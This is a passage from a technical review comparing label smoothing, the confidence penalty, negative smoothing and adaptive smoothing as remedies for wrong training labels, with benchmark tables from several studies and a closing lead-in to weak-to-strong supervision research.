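The formula for the best lead holds for any number of classes, provided all the wrong logits are equal, as they are at the optimum for a single example, but the same lead gives a lower probability when there are more classes. With 30,000 tokens and β = 0.1, the best lead is 11.9 and the given token gets a probability of 0.84. Smoothing at a rate of 0.1 gives a lead of 12.5 and a probability of 0.90. With two classes, the penalty at this β is much weaker than smoothing, but with a language model's vocabulary it is somewhat stronger, so a value of β that works for one task is a poor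 guide to the value needed for another.

### What the penalty does to one wrong label

For the earlier photograph of a cow labelled "camel", the table gives the gradient on the camel logit as the network assigns more probability to that label. A more negative gradient means training pushes harder towards "camel".

| Probability of "camel" | Ordinary loss | Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Penalty, β = 0.1 | Penalty, β = 0.36 |
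|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.950 | −0.900 | −0.964 | −1.000 |
| 0.50 | −0.500 | −0.450 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| 0.90 | −0.100 | −0.050 | −0.080 | −0.029 |
| 0.95 | −0.050 | 0 | −0.036 | 0 |

While the network confidently predicts the correct class, the penalty slightly strengthens the wrong label's effect on training. If a cow is mislabelled "camel" and the network gives "cow" a probability of 95%, the penalty pushes that probability down, which with two classes pushes the probability of "camel" up. The penalty counteracts the wrong label only after "camel" has passed 50%, when the network's prediction has already changed.

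Smoothing's smaller figure in the first row is mostly a matter of scale. Smoothing gives the ordinary loss a weight of 0.9, and its divergence term also pushes towards "camel". Dividing by 0.9 to put both methods in the same form turns −0.900 into −1.000, the same figure as for the penalty with β = 0.36. Multiplying a whole loss by a constant chiefly changes the size of the training steps, so the smaller figure offers no real protection.

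No choice of β solves this problem. Since the penalty ignores the label, changing the label from "cow" to "camel" always changes the gradient on the camel logit by exactly 1. Once the network is confident enough that a correct "cow" label produces no gradient, a wrong "camel" label still produces a gradient of magnitude 1 on the camel logit. Because the best lead, 1/(βp), is always positive, the loss on any single photograph is lowest when the network predicts the given label, right or wrong.

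A large β reduces how much the network gains by memorising. In the earlier example with 200 flipped labels, a network that recognises only the animal settles at a probability of 0.80 for the true class under the ordinary loss, 0.78 with β = 0.1 and 0.66 with β = 1, and its predictions are the same in all three cases. Memorising the flipped labels would then lower the average loss by 0.50, 0.45 and 0.19 respectively. This could delay memorisation, especially alongside weight decay or dropout. But β = 1 also halves the gain from learning to tell cows from camels (0.19 to 0.09), so experiments are needed to determine whether a large β is worthwhile.

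### Six benchmarks

Pereyra and colleagues compared the penalty with label smoothing on six standard tasks, without deliberately corrupting the labels. Lower is better in every row except BLEU. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the next word.

| Task and measure | Baseline | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, error | 1.28% | 1.23% | 1.17% | 1.0 |
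| CIFAR-10 photographs, error | 7.04% | 6.89% | 6.77% | 0.1 |
| Penn Treebank text, perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 | 2.0 |
| English–German translation, BLEU | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.4 | 2.5 |
| TIMIT speech, phoneme error | 23.2% | 21.6% | 22.0% | 1.0 |
| Wall Street Journal speech, word error | 14.2% | 11.3% | 12.7% | not stated |

The penalty did clearly better than smoothing in language modelling, and smoothing did better on the Wall Street Journal recordings. The other differences are small. On MNIST, for example, the gap between the methods is only as large as the standard error of each figure, 0.06 points.

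As with smoothing, the penalty's benefit depended on what else limited overfitting. Without dropout, the penalty raised the translation system's score from 21.24 to 22.52, but with dropout it made no difference. Neither the penalty nor dropout improved results on CIFAR-10 when combined with data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the images.

In the language-modelling test, Pereyra and colleagues also added random label noise at a rate of 0.1, and perplexity fell from 78.4 to 77.7. A small amount of random noise can evidently act as a regulariser, though a weaker one than smoothing or the penalty.

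### Nothing special about label smoothing

Meister and colleagues asked whether the direction of the divergence matters in practice. They built a family of penalties with a parameter α between 0 and 1:

$$J_\alpha(u\|p) = \frac{H\big((1-\alpha)u+\alpha p\big) - (1-\alpha)H(u) - \alpha H(p)}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

The numerator compares the entropy of a mixture of $u$ and $p$ with the average of their separate entropies. As α approaches 0, the expression becomes KL(p‖u), the confidence penalty, and as it approaches 1 it becomes KL(u‖p), label smoothing. They then trained translation systems with many combinations of α and β. The BLEU scores for their Transformer models were:

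| Training | German–English, WMT | German–English, IWSLT | French–English, TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entropy regularisation | 31.1 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Smoothing at the usual rate of 0.1 | 31.3 | 36.9 | 36.5 |
| Smoothing, tuned | 31.7 | 37.2 | 37.5 |
| Confidence penalty, tuned | 31.6 | 37.5 | 37.4 |
| Best α between the two | 32.0 | 37.5 | 37.6 |

After tuning, the penalty and smoothing were at most 0.3 points apart, while scores typically varied by less than 0.1 between random seeds. Tuning mattered at least as much as the choice of method. The best smoothing rates work out to between 0.26 and 0.41, well above the customary 0.1. Meister and colleagues attribute smoothing's advantage in the 2017 translation test to a coarse search, as Pereyra and colleagues had tried only three values of β for that task. On a summarisation task, both methods scored 40.9 on ROUGE-L, which measures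 overlap with reference summaries, against a baseline of 40.5.

The trained model's entropy predicted BLEU much better than α did, and scores were highest at intermediate entropy. A statistical test still found that α had some influence beyond its effect on entropy. Near the smoothing end, models got worse at lower entropy than models near the penalty end did, and they needed a narrower range of β for good results. Meister and colleagues recommend the penalty over smoothing for this reason and because smoothing prevents a model from ruling out impossible words. In models of equal entropy, 54% of words had a probability below e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.00005) with the penalty, compared with 38% with smoothing.

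Their best penalised models were very uncertain. On the TED talks, the best β was 0.95, and the model's average entropy was 86% of the maximum possible. This is plausible given the formula for the best lead, because with this β and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the loss for a single example is lowest when the given token has a probability of only 0.14.

Such a model can still translate well, because the search for the best sentence only compares candidates, but its probabilities are much less useful on their own. When Meister and colleagues translated by sampling words from the models' probabilities, BLEU dropped from 26.0 for the lowest-entropy models to 1.5 for the highest-entropy ones. With the usual search, it stayed between 34.3 and 35.1. Better output under the penalty is therefore not evidence of good calibration.

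### Tests on wrong labels

Few studies have directly tested the penalty on wrong labels. *Maximum Entropy Fine-Grained Classification* (Dubey, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) applied it while fine-tuning networks pretrained on ImageNet to distinguish very similar classes, such as species of birds or models of cars. On a set of 200 bird species, the penalty raised the accuracy of GoogLeNet, an early Inception network, from 68.2% to 74.4%.

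They then randomly permuted the labels of a growing fraction of the bird photographs and found that the network trained with the penalty performed better than the ordinary one. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers only one network, one dataset and random errors, and they present the result as a graph without discussing the size of the effect. The penalised network was also already six points ahead on clean labels, so a higher curve alone would not show that the penalty counteracts noise.

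Dubey and colleagues explain the gains on clean labels with a bound on the weights $w$ of the last layer:

$$\|w\|_2 \ge \frac{\log K - \mathbb{E}[H(p)]}{2\sqrt{\nu}}$$

Here ν is the total variance of the layer's input features. If the images are very similar, ν is small, and the network can be confident only if its weights are large, which makes overfitting more likely. The bound doesn't prove that the penalty improves accuracy, and Dubey and colleagues call it mainly expository, but their experiments fit the idea. On a subset of ImageNet with only dog breeds, the penalty raised accuracy by 2.6 points with GoogLeNet and 1.9 with ResNet-50. On the same number of randomly chosen classes, it raised accuracy by less than half a point with either network.

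With β = 1, the same GoogLeNet had an average confidence of 0.34 on the bird photographs, compared with 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning. If these averages come from test images, the penalty turned moderate overconfidence into severe underconfidence while improving accuracy.

A related method has better results under label noise. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Go Small and Similar*, penalise the squared distance of every logit from a small constant. With half the labels in CIFAR-100 flipped at random, this raised a ResNet-56's test accuracy from 45.6% to 57.4%. With 45% of the labels flipped to a similar class, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 51.8%. Penalising a network's outputs can therefore help considerably against wrong labels, but these results don't carry over to the confidence penalty, because the squared penalty keeps growing with the logits while the entropy penalty levels off.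 Cheng and colleagues tested the confidence penalty only on clean labels, where it lowered a larger network's error from 18.63% to 18.41%.

The most direct criticism comes from Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *ProSelfLC*. They compare the penalty with label correction, which mixes the network's own prediction into the target. If $y$ is the given label, they write the two targets as

$$q_{\text{penalty}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,y - \varepsilon p \qquad\qquad q_{\text{correction}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,y + \varepsilon p$$

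For the mislabelled cow, a large enough ε in the right-hand formula makes "cow" the leading class in the target. The left-hand formula subtracts the network's probability for "cow", so "camel" always stays in the lead. This notation describes the mechanism poorly because the target changes with the prediction. If the target were held fixed while computing the gradient, the subtracted part would cancel and the penalty would only rescale the loss. But the conclusion that the penalty cannot correct a label agrees with the positive best lead derived above.

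Wang and colleagues also question whether overconfidence is the right problem to address. They trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise. Before the networks began to fit the noise, their confidence was far below their accuracy, and the gap widened as the noise rate rose from 20% to 40%. During this phase, the penalty lowers confidence that is already too low. Part of the gap comes from measuring confidence as one minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum. On this measure, a network that gives one of 100 classes a probability of 80% and spreads the rest evenly scores only 0.69. Some underconfidence is to be expected anyway, because a network that has learned the true classes from labels with 40% errors should give the true class a probability of about 60% while being right much more often.

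By the end of training, the networks were overconfident on the wrongly labelled training images and underconfident on the correctly labelled ones. A penalty that applies equally to all confident outputs cannot correct both problems. Wang and colleagues ran ordinary training, smoothing and the penalty in the same code, and conclude from tests on images and proteins that rewarding confidence in corrected labels works better than penalising confidence. But their method also replaces labels and relies more on the network's predictions as training proceeds, so its success cannot be attributed to higher confidence alone.

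## Whether smoothing helps when labels are wrong at random

People who recommend label smoothing against wrong labels usually argue that large networks eventually fit the wrong labels in their training data, that fitting a wrong label requires high confidence in it, and that smoothing should limit the damage because it caps confidence.

Experiments on memorisation showed that networks fit wrong labels, but they don't need high confidence to do so. With two classes, any probability above 50% is enough, and smoothing at a rate of 0.1 only lowers the target for the given class to 95%. That class has the highest target whenever the smoothing rate is below 1, so the lower target doesn't prevent a network from memorising a wrong label.

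The cap also applies only to the training photographs. On new images, a smoothed network can still be extremely confident and wrong. Xia and colleagues tested one that mistook pavement for road in this way. Where the cap does hold, it limits the loss from a mistake. The loss is ln 20, or about 3, for a wrong answer at 95% confidence, and about 10 for a wrong answer whose logit leads the correct one by 10. This is a reason to expect lower test loss, but not more correct answers.

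A better version of the argument compares how much a network reduces its loss by memorising wrong labels with how much it does so by learning the real pattern. In the earlier example with 200 flipped labels, memorising them lowers the average loss by 0.50 under ordinary cross-entropy. With smoothing at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.54 to 0.20, a reduction of 0.34, which is about a third smaller. Smoothing shrinks the reduction from learning to tell cows from camels by only about a fifth, from 0.19 to 0.15. It therefore shifts the balance slightly away from memorising and towards the pattern that many photographs share.

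### Smoothing as extra label noise

The main objection is that smoothing amounts to adding noise. Suppose that, each time a photograph comes up in training, its label has a probability ε of being swapped for a class drawn at random from all $K$. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the average loss over these draws is exactly the smoothed loss. With two classes, 20% flips and a smoothing rate of 0.1, nine labels in ten stay as they are, with a 20% chance of being wrong, and the tenth is wrong half the time. The effective flip rate becomes

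$$0.9\times 0.2 + 0.1\times 0.5 = 0.23$$

This added noise should do less harm than real flips. A photograph with a flipped label keeps that label throughout training, so the network can memorise the error. Smoothing adds the same small share of every class to each photograph's label, so it introduces no errors specific to individual photographs that the network could memorise.

Smoothing leaves the most probable class unchanged. If a fraction $\eta_k$ of similar photographs have the label $k$, their average smoothed target for that class is $(1-\varepsilon)\eta_k + \varepsilon/K$, so a larger fraction always gives a larger target. For cows with 20% flips, smoothing at 0.1 lowers the average target for "cow" from 0.80 to 0.77, still far above the target for "camel". Given unlimited data and a network flexible enough to match these averages, the predicted classes would be the same with or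 without smoothing. Any gain in accuracy must come from finite data and the way smoothing regularises the network.

For the same reason, smoothing cannot restore the right answer when the noise has changed the most common label. Symmetric noise with two classes changes it only if more than half the labels flip. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) points out that with any other kind of noise, the classifier that best fits the noisy labels may not be the best one for clean labels. Suppose labellers call 20% of cows camels but never make the opposite mistake, and a blurry photograph has a 55% chance of showing a cow. Its chance of being labelled "cow" is 44%. Smoothing at 0.1 raises the target only to 44.6%, so the prediction remains "camel".

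### The test at 20% noise

In *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) set out to test these competing intuitions. They began by comparing smoothing with loss correction, which comes in two forms. Forward correction, the form described earlier, multiplies the network's output by the transition matrix $T$. Backward correction leaves the output alone and combines the losses for the different classes using the inverse of $T$. With 20% flips between two classes,

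$$T^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.33 & -0.33 \\ -0.33 & 1.33 \end{pmatrix}$$

A photograph labelled "cow" then incurs 1.33 times the loss for "cow" minus 0.33 times the loss for "camel". If the photograph actually shows a cow, the "camel" terms cancel when averaged over the random flips, leaving exactly the loss for the correct label.

For symmetric noise, backward correction and smoothing both combine the given label with a uniform vector, but smoothing adds the vector and backward correction subtracts it. In theory, smoothing therefore moves the loss in the wrong direction.

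Lukasik and colleagues nevertheless found that smoothing helped. They corrupted 20% of the training labels symmetrically, left the test labels clean and ran each CIFAR experiment five times. The table gives test accuracy with the smoothing rate and the corresponding setting for both corrections set to 0.1.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Smoothing | Forward correction | Backward correction |
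|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 80.8% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 57.1% | 60.7% | 61.3% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 54.9% | 59.0% | 60.0% | 52.3% |

The comparison is unfavourable to the corrections, because the theoretically correct setting for this noise is about 0.2. When Lukasik and colleagues varied the setting, all three methods did better on CIFAR with values well above the true noise rate, and loss correction generally reached the highest accuracy. Estimating $T$ from the noisy data worked less well, and forward correction with an estimated matrix scored within 0.2 points of ordinary training in every row.

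On ImageNet, smoothing helped much less. Accuracy rose from 70.9% to 71.6% at the best smoothing rate, 0.2, and fell to 70.6% at 0.6. Forward correction reached 72.9% to 73.4% at every setting tested.

The most direct evidence that smoothing reduces memorisation comes from the training images. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-32 trained without smoothing predicted the wrong training label for 17.9% of the mislabelled images and the true class for 39.9%. With smoothing at 0.2, those figures were 8.3% and 53.0%. Accuracy on the correctly labelled images also rose, from 86.8% to 88.3%. However, even without smoothing, this network memorised fewer than a fifth of the wrong labels, whereas the MNIST networks of Baygorrea and Gomes memorised nearly all of them. Modestly reducing the reward for memorising may matter more when memorising is already difficult.

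Smoothing lowered confidence in both the wrong labels and the true ones, while the two corrections raised it in both. The same network's expected calibration error was 0.111 with ordinary training, 0.108 with smoothing at 0.1 and 0.156 with smoothing at 0.2, the rate that halved memorisation. Both corrections had larger calibration errors than smoothing at either rate.

### Why a biased loss can still help

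Lukasik and colleagues attribute their result to shrinkage, meaning that smoothing pulls a model's weights towards zero. They proved that, for a linear classifier, the part of the smoothed loss that doesn't depend on the labels is smallest when all the weights are zero. Weight decay has a similar effect.

One illustration used two tight clouds of points, one for each class, with 5% of the negative labels flipped to positive. The flips shifted the logistic regression boundary towards the negative cloud. Smoothing at rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 moved it progressively back towards the midpoint between the clouds, and a penalty on the squared weights had a similar effect.

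The targets show why, if we treat each cloud as a single point. Without smoothing, the positive cloud has no contradictory labels, so its logit keeps growing, while the negative cloud's logit settles at −2.9. The boundary, where the logit crosses zero, therefore moves ever closer to the negatives. With smoothing at 0.1, the two logits settle at 2.9 and −2.3, which puts the boundary 43% of the way from the negative cloud to the positive one. At 0.5 it is 47% of the way. The predicted class is correct within both clouds in every case, and smoothing changes it only in the empty space between them, which is how smoothing can improve accuracy on new points.

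Ko, Yi and Yun (2022), in *A Gift from Label Smoothing*, extend the explanation to networks that learn their own features. They connect smoothing with Lipschitz regularisation, which penalises a network whose output changes rapidly when its input changes slightly. A network needs such rapid changes to memorise one flipped label among many similar photographs. Their theorems cover only the extreme case in which the smoothing term has shrunk the features of all training images to zero, so the network has learned nothing. But they also found that the features of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 became smaller and less sensitive to the input as the smoothing rate rose.

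The shrinkage account remains incomplete, since Lukasik and colleagues leave open how to combine it with their finding that the smoothed loss is biased. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) likewise notes that there was little theory to explain smoothing's advantages over loss correction beyond the general idea that smoothing is conservative.

### Distillation from noisy labels

Müller and colleagues found that, on clean data, smoothing improves a teacher network but can harm its student. Lukasik and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20% label noise, using teachers and students of the same size. On CIFAR-100, students of ordinary teachers reached 64.0% accuracy with ResNet-32 and 64.3% with ResNet-56. Students of smoothed teachers reached 64.5% and 65.6%, and students of teachers trained with forward correction reached 66.7% and 66.4%. Smoothing the student instead of the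 teacher made almost no difference.

Smoothing the teacher did no harm under noise, but the benefit was small. Distillation alone raised ResNet-32's accuracy from 57.1% to 64.0%, a larger gain than smoothing alone gave. On CIFAR-10, the gains from a smoothed teacher were much larger, at 6.5 and 9.1 points, but the baselines are suspect. The accuracies reported for students of unsmoothed teachers, 80.44% and 77.98%, are identical to those for networks trained without any teacher, so the gains may include the effect of distillation itself.

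### Negative label smoothing

If smoothing adds noise, a smoothing rate below zero should subtract it. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022) develop this idea in *To Smooth or Not?*. Let $r^*$ be the best smoothing rate on clean data and $e$ the flip rate between two classes. With a rate of $r$ on the noisy labels, the average target for the true class equals the clean one when

$$(1-e)\left(1-\frac{r}{2}\right)+e\,\frac{r}{2}=1-\frac{r^*}{2} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad r=\frac{r^*-2e}{1-2e}$$

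For $r^*=0.1$ and $e=0.2$, the smoothing rate is −0.5, which gives the labelled class a target of 1.25 and the other class −0.25. For a true cow, the average target for the cow class is 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.95, the same as with smoothing at 0.1 on clean labels.

| Rate | Target for the given class | Target for the other class | Average target for the true class with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
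| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.95 |
| −0.67 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1.00 |

The last row has the same weights as backward correction, which is negative smoothing at the rate $-2e/(1-2e)$. The formula gives the same rate when $r^*$ is zero. Wei and colleagues include forward correction in the equivalence, but forward correction is equivalent only in the best solution given unlimited data. Unlike negative smoothing, the forward loss is never negative, and it treats individual photographs differently.

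According to the formula, the best smoothing rate becomes negative once the flip rate exceeds half of $r^*$. If the best rate on clean data is $r^* = 0.1$, positive smoothing is best only when fewer than 5% of labels are flipped. For $K$ classes the threshold is $(K-1)r^*/K$, which is 9% wrong labels with ten classes and the same $r^*$.

Restoring the average target doesn't improve accuracy by itself. The true class has an average target above one half in every row of the table, so with unlimited data all four rates would lead to the same predicted classes. Negative smoothing corrects the loss of confidence that random flips cause, and any further benefit again depends on the data being finite.

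### What happens without a warm-up

With finite data, negative targets have a serious drawback. For a single photograph, the loss at a rate of −0.5 is

$$-1.25\,\log p + 0.25\,\log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the given label. This falls without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Xia and colleagues show in an appendix that the softmax can never match a target outside the range from 0 to 1, so the gradient never vanishes and training can become unstable. If the network only learns the average over many similar photographs, the target is a reachable 0.95. If it can tell the photographs apart, it can reduce the loss indefinitely by becoming certain of every given label, including the wrong ones. Positive smoothing reduces the gain from memorising, while negative smoothing makes it unlimited.

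Wei and colleagues saw both behaviours with a small network on Waveform, a dataset with two classes. Ordinary training on clean labels gave an average loss of 0.180. With 10% of the labels flipped, the loss was similar (0.198) at the formula's smoothing rate of −0.25, but about −61,900 at a rate of −1.5.

They therefore warm up for 120 epochs with ordinary cross-entropy before switching to negative smoothing. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of labels moved to the next class, a smoothing rate of −0.4 gave 19.7% accuracy without the warm-up and 89.6% with it. On CIFAR-100, with 40% symmetric noise, a rate of −0.8 gave 22.6% without the warm-up and 57.5% with it.

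The second stage lasts 100 epochs at a learning rate of one millionth, a thousandth of the rate at the end of the warm-up. With such small steps, the network can memorise little more. Ordinary training lasts 200 epochs on a different schedule, and Wei and colleagues don't report accuracy at the end of the warm-up, so some of the improvement over ordinary training may come from the warm-up schedule.

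### Results for both signs

The clearest support for the formula comes from AG News, a set of news articles on four topics. Wei and colleagues added symmetric noise and compared fixed rates with the rate the formula gives, taking $r^*$ as zero.

| Wrong labels | Smoothing at 0.2 | Ordinary training | Rate from the formula | Accuracy at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.8% | 88.2% | 0 | 88.2% |
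| 10% | 87.0% | 87.8% | −0.15 | 88.0% |
| 20% | 85.7% | 86.8% | −0.36 | 87.8% |
| 30% | 83.5% | 85.2% | −0.67 | 87.2% |
| 40% | 81.0% | 82.4% | −1.14 | 86.4% |

Positive smoothing reduced accuracy at every noise level, while a negative smoothing rate matched to the noise level lost less than two points even with 40% of the labels wrong. A mismatched rate did much worse, with the rate suited to 40% noise reaching only 72.4% accuracy on clean labels.

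The results on CIFAR with a ResNet-34 are less consistent. The last column shows results for the method of Liu and colleagues, which trains a network to keep its predictions close to its earlier ones.

| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Forward correction | Smoothing | Negative smoothing | Early-learning regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 86.5% | 84.9% | 90.2% | 89.1% | 92.6% |
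| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 82.7% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 74.0% | 74.0% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% to the next class | 88.6% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 30% to the next class | 86.1% | 88.3% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 48.2% | 53.0% | 55.2% | 58.5% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% symmetric | 38.3% | 41.6% | 41.6% | 46.6% | 60.5% |

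Positive smoothing did better than negative smoothing at 20% noise but worse at higher rates. Both improved on ordinary training in every row, but early-learning regularisation was well ahead of both, by more than ten points at 60% noise. These figures are the best accuracy each method reached on the test set, so they overstate how well all the methods perform, especially those with a rate to tune.

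The CIFAR-10 results don't confirm the formula for the best rate. In a finer comparison, the best rate on clean labels was −0.4. From that rate, the formula gives best rates of about −0.8, −1.5 and −3.2 for 20%, 40% and 60% symmetric noise, but in all three cases accuracy was highest at −6, the lowest rate Wei and colleagues tried. They say results aren't very sensitive to the exact negative rate once the network has had a warm-up.

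Wei and colleagues also tested both methods on real errors, in Clothing1M and in new human annotations of CIFAR. On Clothing1M, ordinary training reached 68.9% accuracy, smoothing 73.4% and negative smoothing 74.2%. On three versions of the CIFAR-10 human labels with different amounts of error, smoothing gained between 3.8 and 5.1 points over ordinary training, and negative smoothing was at most half a point better than smoothing. On the human labels for CIFAR-100, smoothing barely helped (55.8% against 55.5%), while negative smoothing reached 58.6%.

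It is odd that positive and negative label smoothing, which change the targets in opposite ways, give almost the same gain on CIFAR-10. The figures for ordinary training came from a public leaderboard, so the part of the gain common to both may come from differences in training rather than from smoothing.

The theory assumes that the chance of a flip does not depend on the photograph, which is probably untrue of human errors. To apply it, developers also need the flip rate, which they usually have to estimate, and the best smoothing rate for clean data, which they rarely know. Wei and colleagues suggest assuming that this smoothing rate is zero. If the classes have different flip rates, no single smoothing rate removes the whole bias, and the network becomes too confident in the class with fewer errors.

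### How both findings can hold

The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Lukasik and colleagues tested only 20% noise on images, and at that level the CIFAR-10 results from Wei and colleagues also favour positive smoothing.

Positive and negative smoothing also correct different faults. Random flips lower the average target for the true class and give the network individual errors to memorise. Positive smoothing lowers that average slightly further but reduces the gain from memorising, which helps a network that trains on the noisy labels from the start. Negative smoothing restores the average but increases the gain from memorising, so it works only if something else prevents memorisation, such as a warm-up followed by tiny steps or a model too small to memorise much.

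Heavier noise makes positive smoothing less attractive because smoothing weakens an already faint signal. With two classes and 40% flips, learning to recognise the animal lowers the average loss by only 0.020, and smoothing at 0.1 reduces this to 0.016. Memorising still lowers the loss far more, by 0.48 with smoothing and 0.67 without.

The same distinction explains why another derivation of the best rate reaches the opposite conclusion. Chen, Ziyin and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*, assume that a network reproduces every smoothed training target exactly. Let $t$ be the target for the given class and $a$ the share of correct labels. A photograph with a correct label then gives the true class a probability of $t$, and one with a wrong label gives it $1-t$. The average loss against the true labels is

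$$-a\log t-(1-a)\log(1-t)$$

which is lowest at $t=a$. With 20% flips the best target is 0.8, a smoothing rate of +0.4, where the formula from Wei and colleagues gives −0.67 if $r^*$ is zero. Chen and colleagues assume that the network memorises every label, and Wei and colleagues assume in effect that it memorises none. A real network moves from the second condition towards the first as training continues.

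This also explains why Chen and colleagues equate forward correction with positive smoothing, while Wei and colleagues equate it with negative smoothing. Chen and colleagues look at the output after it is multiplied by $T$, when it approximates the noisy labels, whereas Wei and colleagues look at it before, when it approximates the true ones.

Chen and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they were close to fitting the training set. The measured test loss closely followed their prediction, but accuracy did not. On MNIST, the target probabilities for the given class that gave the best accuracy were lower than those that gave the best loss. When 15% or more of the labels were wrong, very strong smoothing gave the lowest error, and no smoothing was better than a little. Weak smoothing, with targets of 0.95 or 0.9, helped only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.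 With more noise, it reduced accuracy by up to 8%.

That is hard to reconcile with the gains Lukasik and colleagues report at a smoothing rate of 0.1 and 20% noise. The difference may be because Chen and colleagues used no weight decay and trained close to convergence, which gave their networks more opportunity to memorise. When they stopped training early, the best smoothing rate varied without any clear pattern. They thought this suggested that early stopping might make smoothing unnecessary.

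Wei and colleagues' results on Waveform similarly show that the loss is a poor guide to which smoothing rate gives the highest accuracy. With 10% of labels flipped, the formula's rate brought the loss close to its value with clean labels, but accuracy was highest at a rate of +0.6 (94.3%, against 93.9% at −0.2).

Errors in the validation labels also affect the choice of smoothing rate. If 20% of both training and validation labels flip independently, a memorised label agrees with a validation label 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Under the same theory, the validation loss is then lowest at a target of 0.68, which corresponds to a smoothing rate of 0.64 instead of 0.4.

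### Adaptive smoothing

A single smoothing rate softens correct and wrong labels equally. Ko and colleagues instead set each image's rate to one minus the probability that the network assigns to the given label, so labels with the lowest probability are smoothed most. Bahavan and colleagues do nearly the reverse, smoothing ambiguous images least.

It matters whether the smoothing rate depends on the network's current confidence in a label or on a running average. Suppose the rate is $1-p$, where $p$ is the current probability of the given label. With two classes, the standard smoothing formula then gives a target of $(1+p)/2$, halfway between the current probability and certainty. This halves the gradient from correct and wrong labels alike and never stops the network from memorising. Ko and colleagues use a running average because the current confidence fluctuates too much to separate clean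 labels from noisy ones. The average also has the advantage of responding slowly. If the network's average confidence in a wrong "camel" label is still 0.1, the rate is 0.9 and the target is only 0.55, while a correct label with an average confidence of 0.9 has a target of 0.95.

Their full method, ALASCA, applies this adaptive smoothing to small extra classifiers attached to intermediate layers. Heavy smoothing can blur the main classifier's estimates, and they found that smoothing the extra classifiers instead worked better. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, accuracy rose from 78.2% with standard training to 88.0%, and on CIFAR-100 from 42.5% to 59.7%. When 40% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong in a way that depended on the image, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 81.4%.

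These gains are much larger than those from uniform smoothing, but the extra classifiers also contribute by voting on the final prediction. In addition, Ko and colleagues took the baselines for symmetric noise from earlier work. The size of the gains is therefore weak evidence of how much adaptive smoothing helps on its own.

*Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) describes several other ways to set the smoothing rate, including stronger smoothing near the boundary between classes. It also shows that variational learning, which learns a distribution over each weight instead of one value, has an effect equivalent to adaptive smoothing, so developers who use it may not need to design a separate rule for setting the rate.

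### Tests on human labels since 2025

On the human labels for CIFAR-100, newer loss functions have outperformed negative smoothing. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reports accuracies of 55.5% for ordinary training, 57.0% for forward correction, 58.6% for negative smoothing and 62.2% for its own method, ANTIDOTE. The negative smoothing figure matches the one Wei and colleagues published to the second decimal, and both papers rank the method above forward correction, so the result is probably not an independent replication. The accuracies again come from each method's best epoch on the test set.

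*PENEX* (2025) compares a new loss based on the AdaBoost algorithm with four simpler ones: ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing, the confidence penalty and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well. On CIFAR-10 with human labels, the new loss had the best calibration but tied with at least one of the simpler losses for the highest accuracy.

In a test on text, positive smoothing was useful only in a narrow range. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) trained the language model BERT on noisy labels to judge how difficult sentences are, and tried smoothing rates from 0 to 0.2. A rate of 0.1 worked best, and performance was already worse at 0.15. Lukasik and colleagues got their best results on CIFAR with much stronger smoothing, so a rate that suits one task may be harmful in another.

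Researchers who work on heavier noise tend to give smoothing a minor role. The survey of methods in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes smoothing and similar regularisers as easy to combine with other techniques but often inadequate when noise is severe. The method in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) separates images whose labels appear clean from the rest. It applies label smoothing only to the clean group, to improve generalisation, and replaces the suspect labels with targets based on the predictions of a second, slowly changing copy of the network.

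## Raising confidence when the labeller's errors are systematic

Label smoothing and the confidence penalty don't stop a network from learning a labeller's systematic errors, because under both the given label is still the best answer for every photograph. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead proposed an extra loss term that rewards a model for confidence in its own prediction, even when that prediction contradicts the label.

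### A weak model in place of a human labeller

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Developers steer language models largely with human ratings of their answers, which works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, raters often can't tell whether it is good. Their mistakes are also likely to be systematic, because the same things tend to mislead most people.

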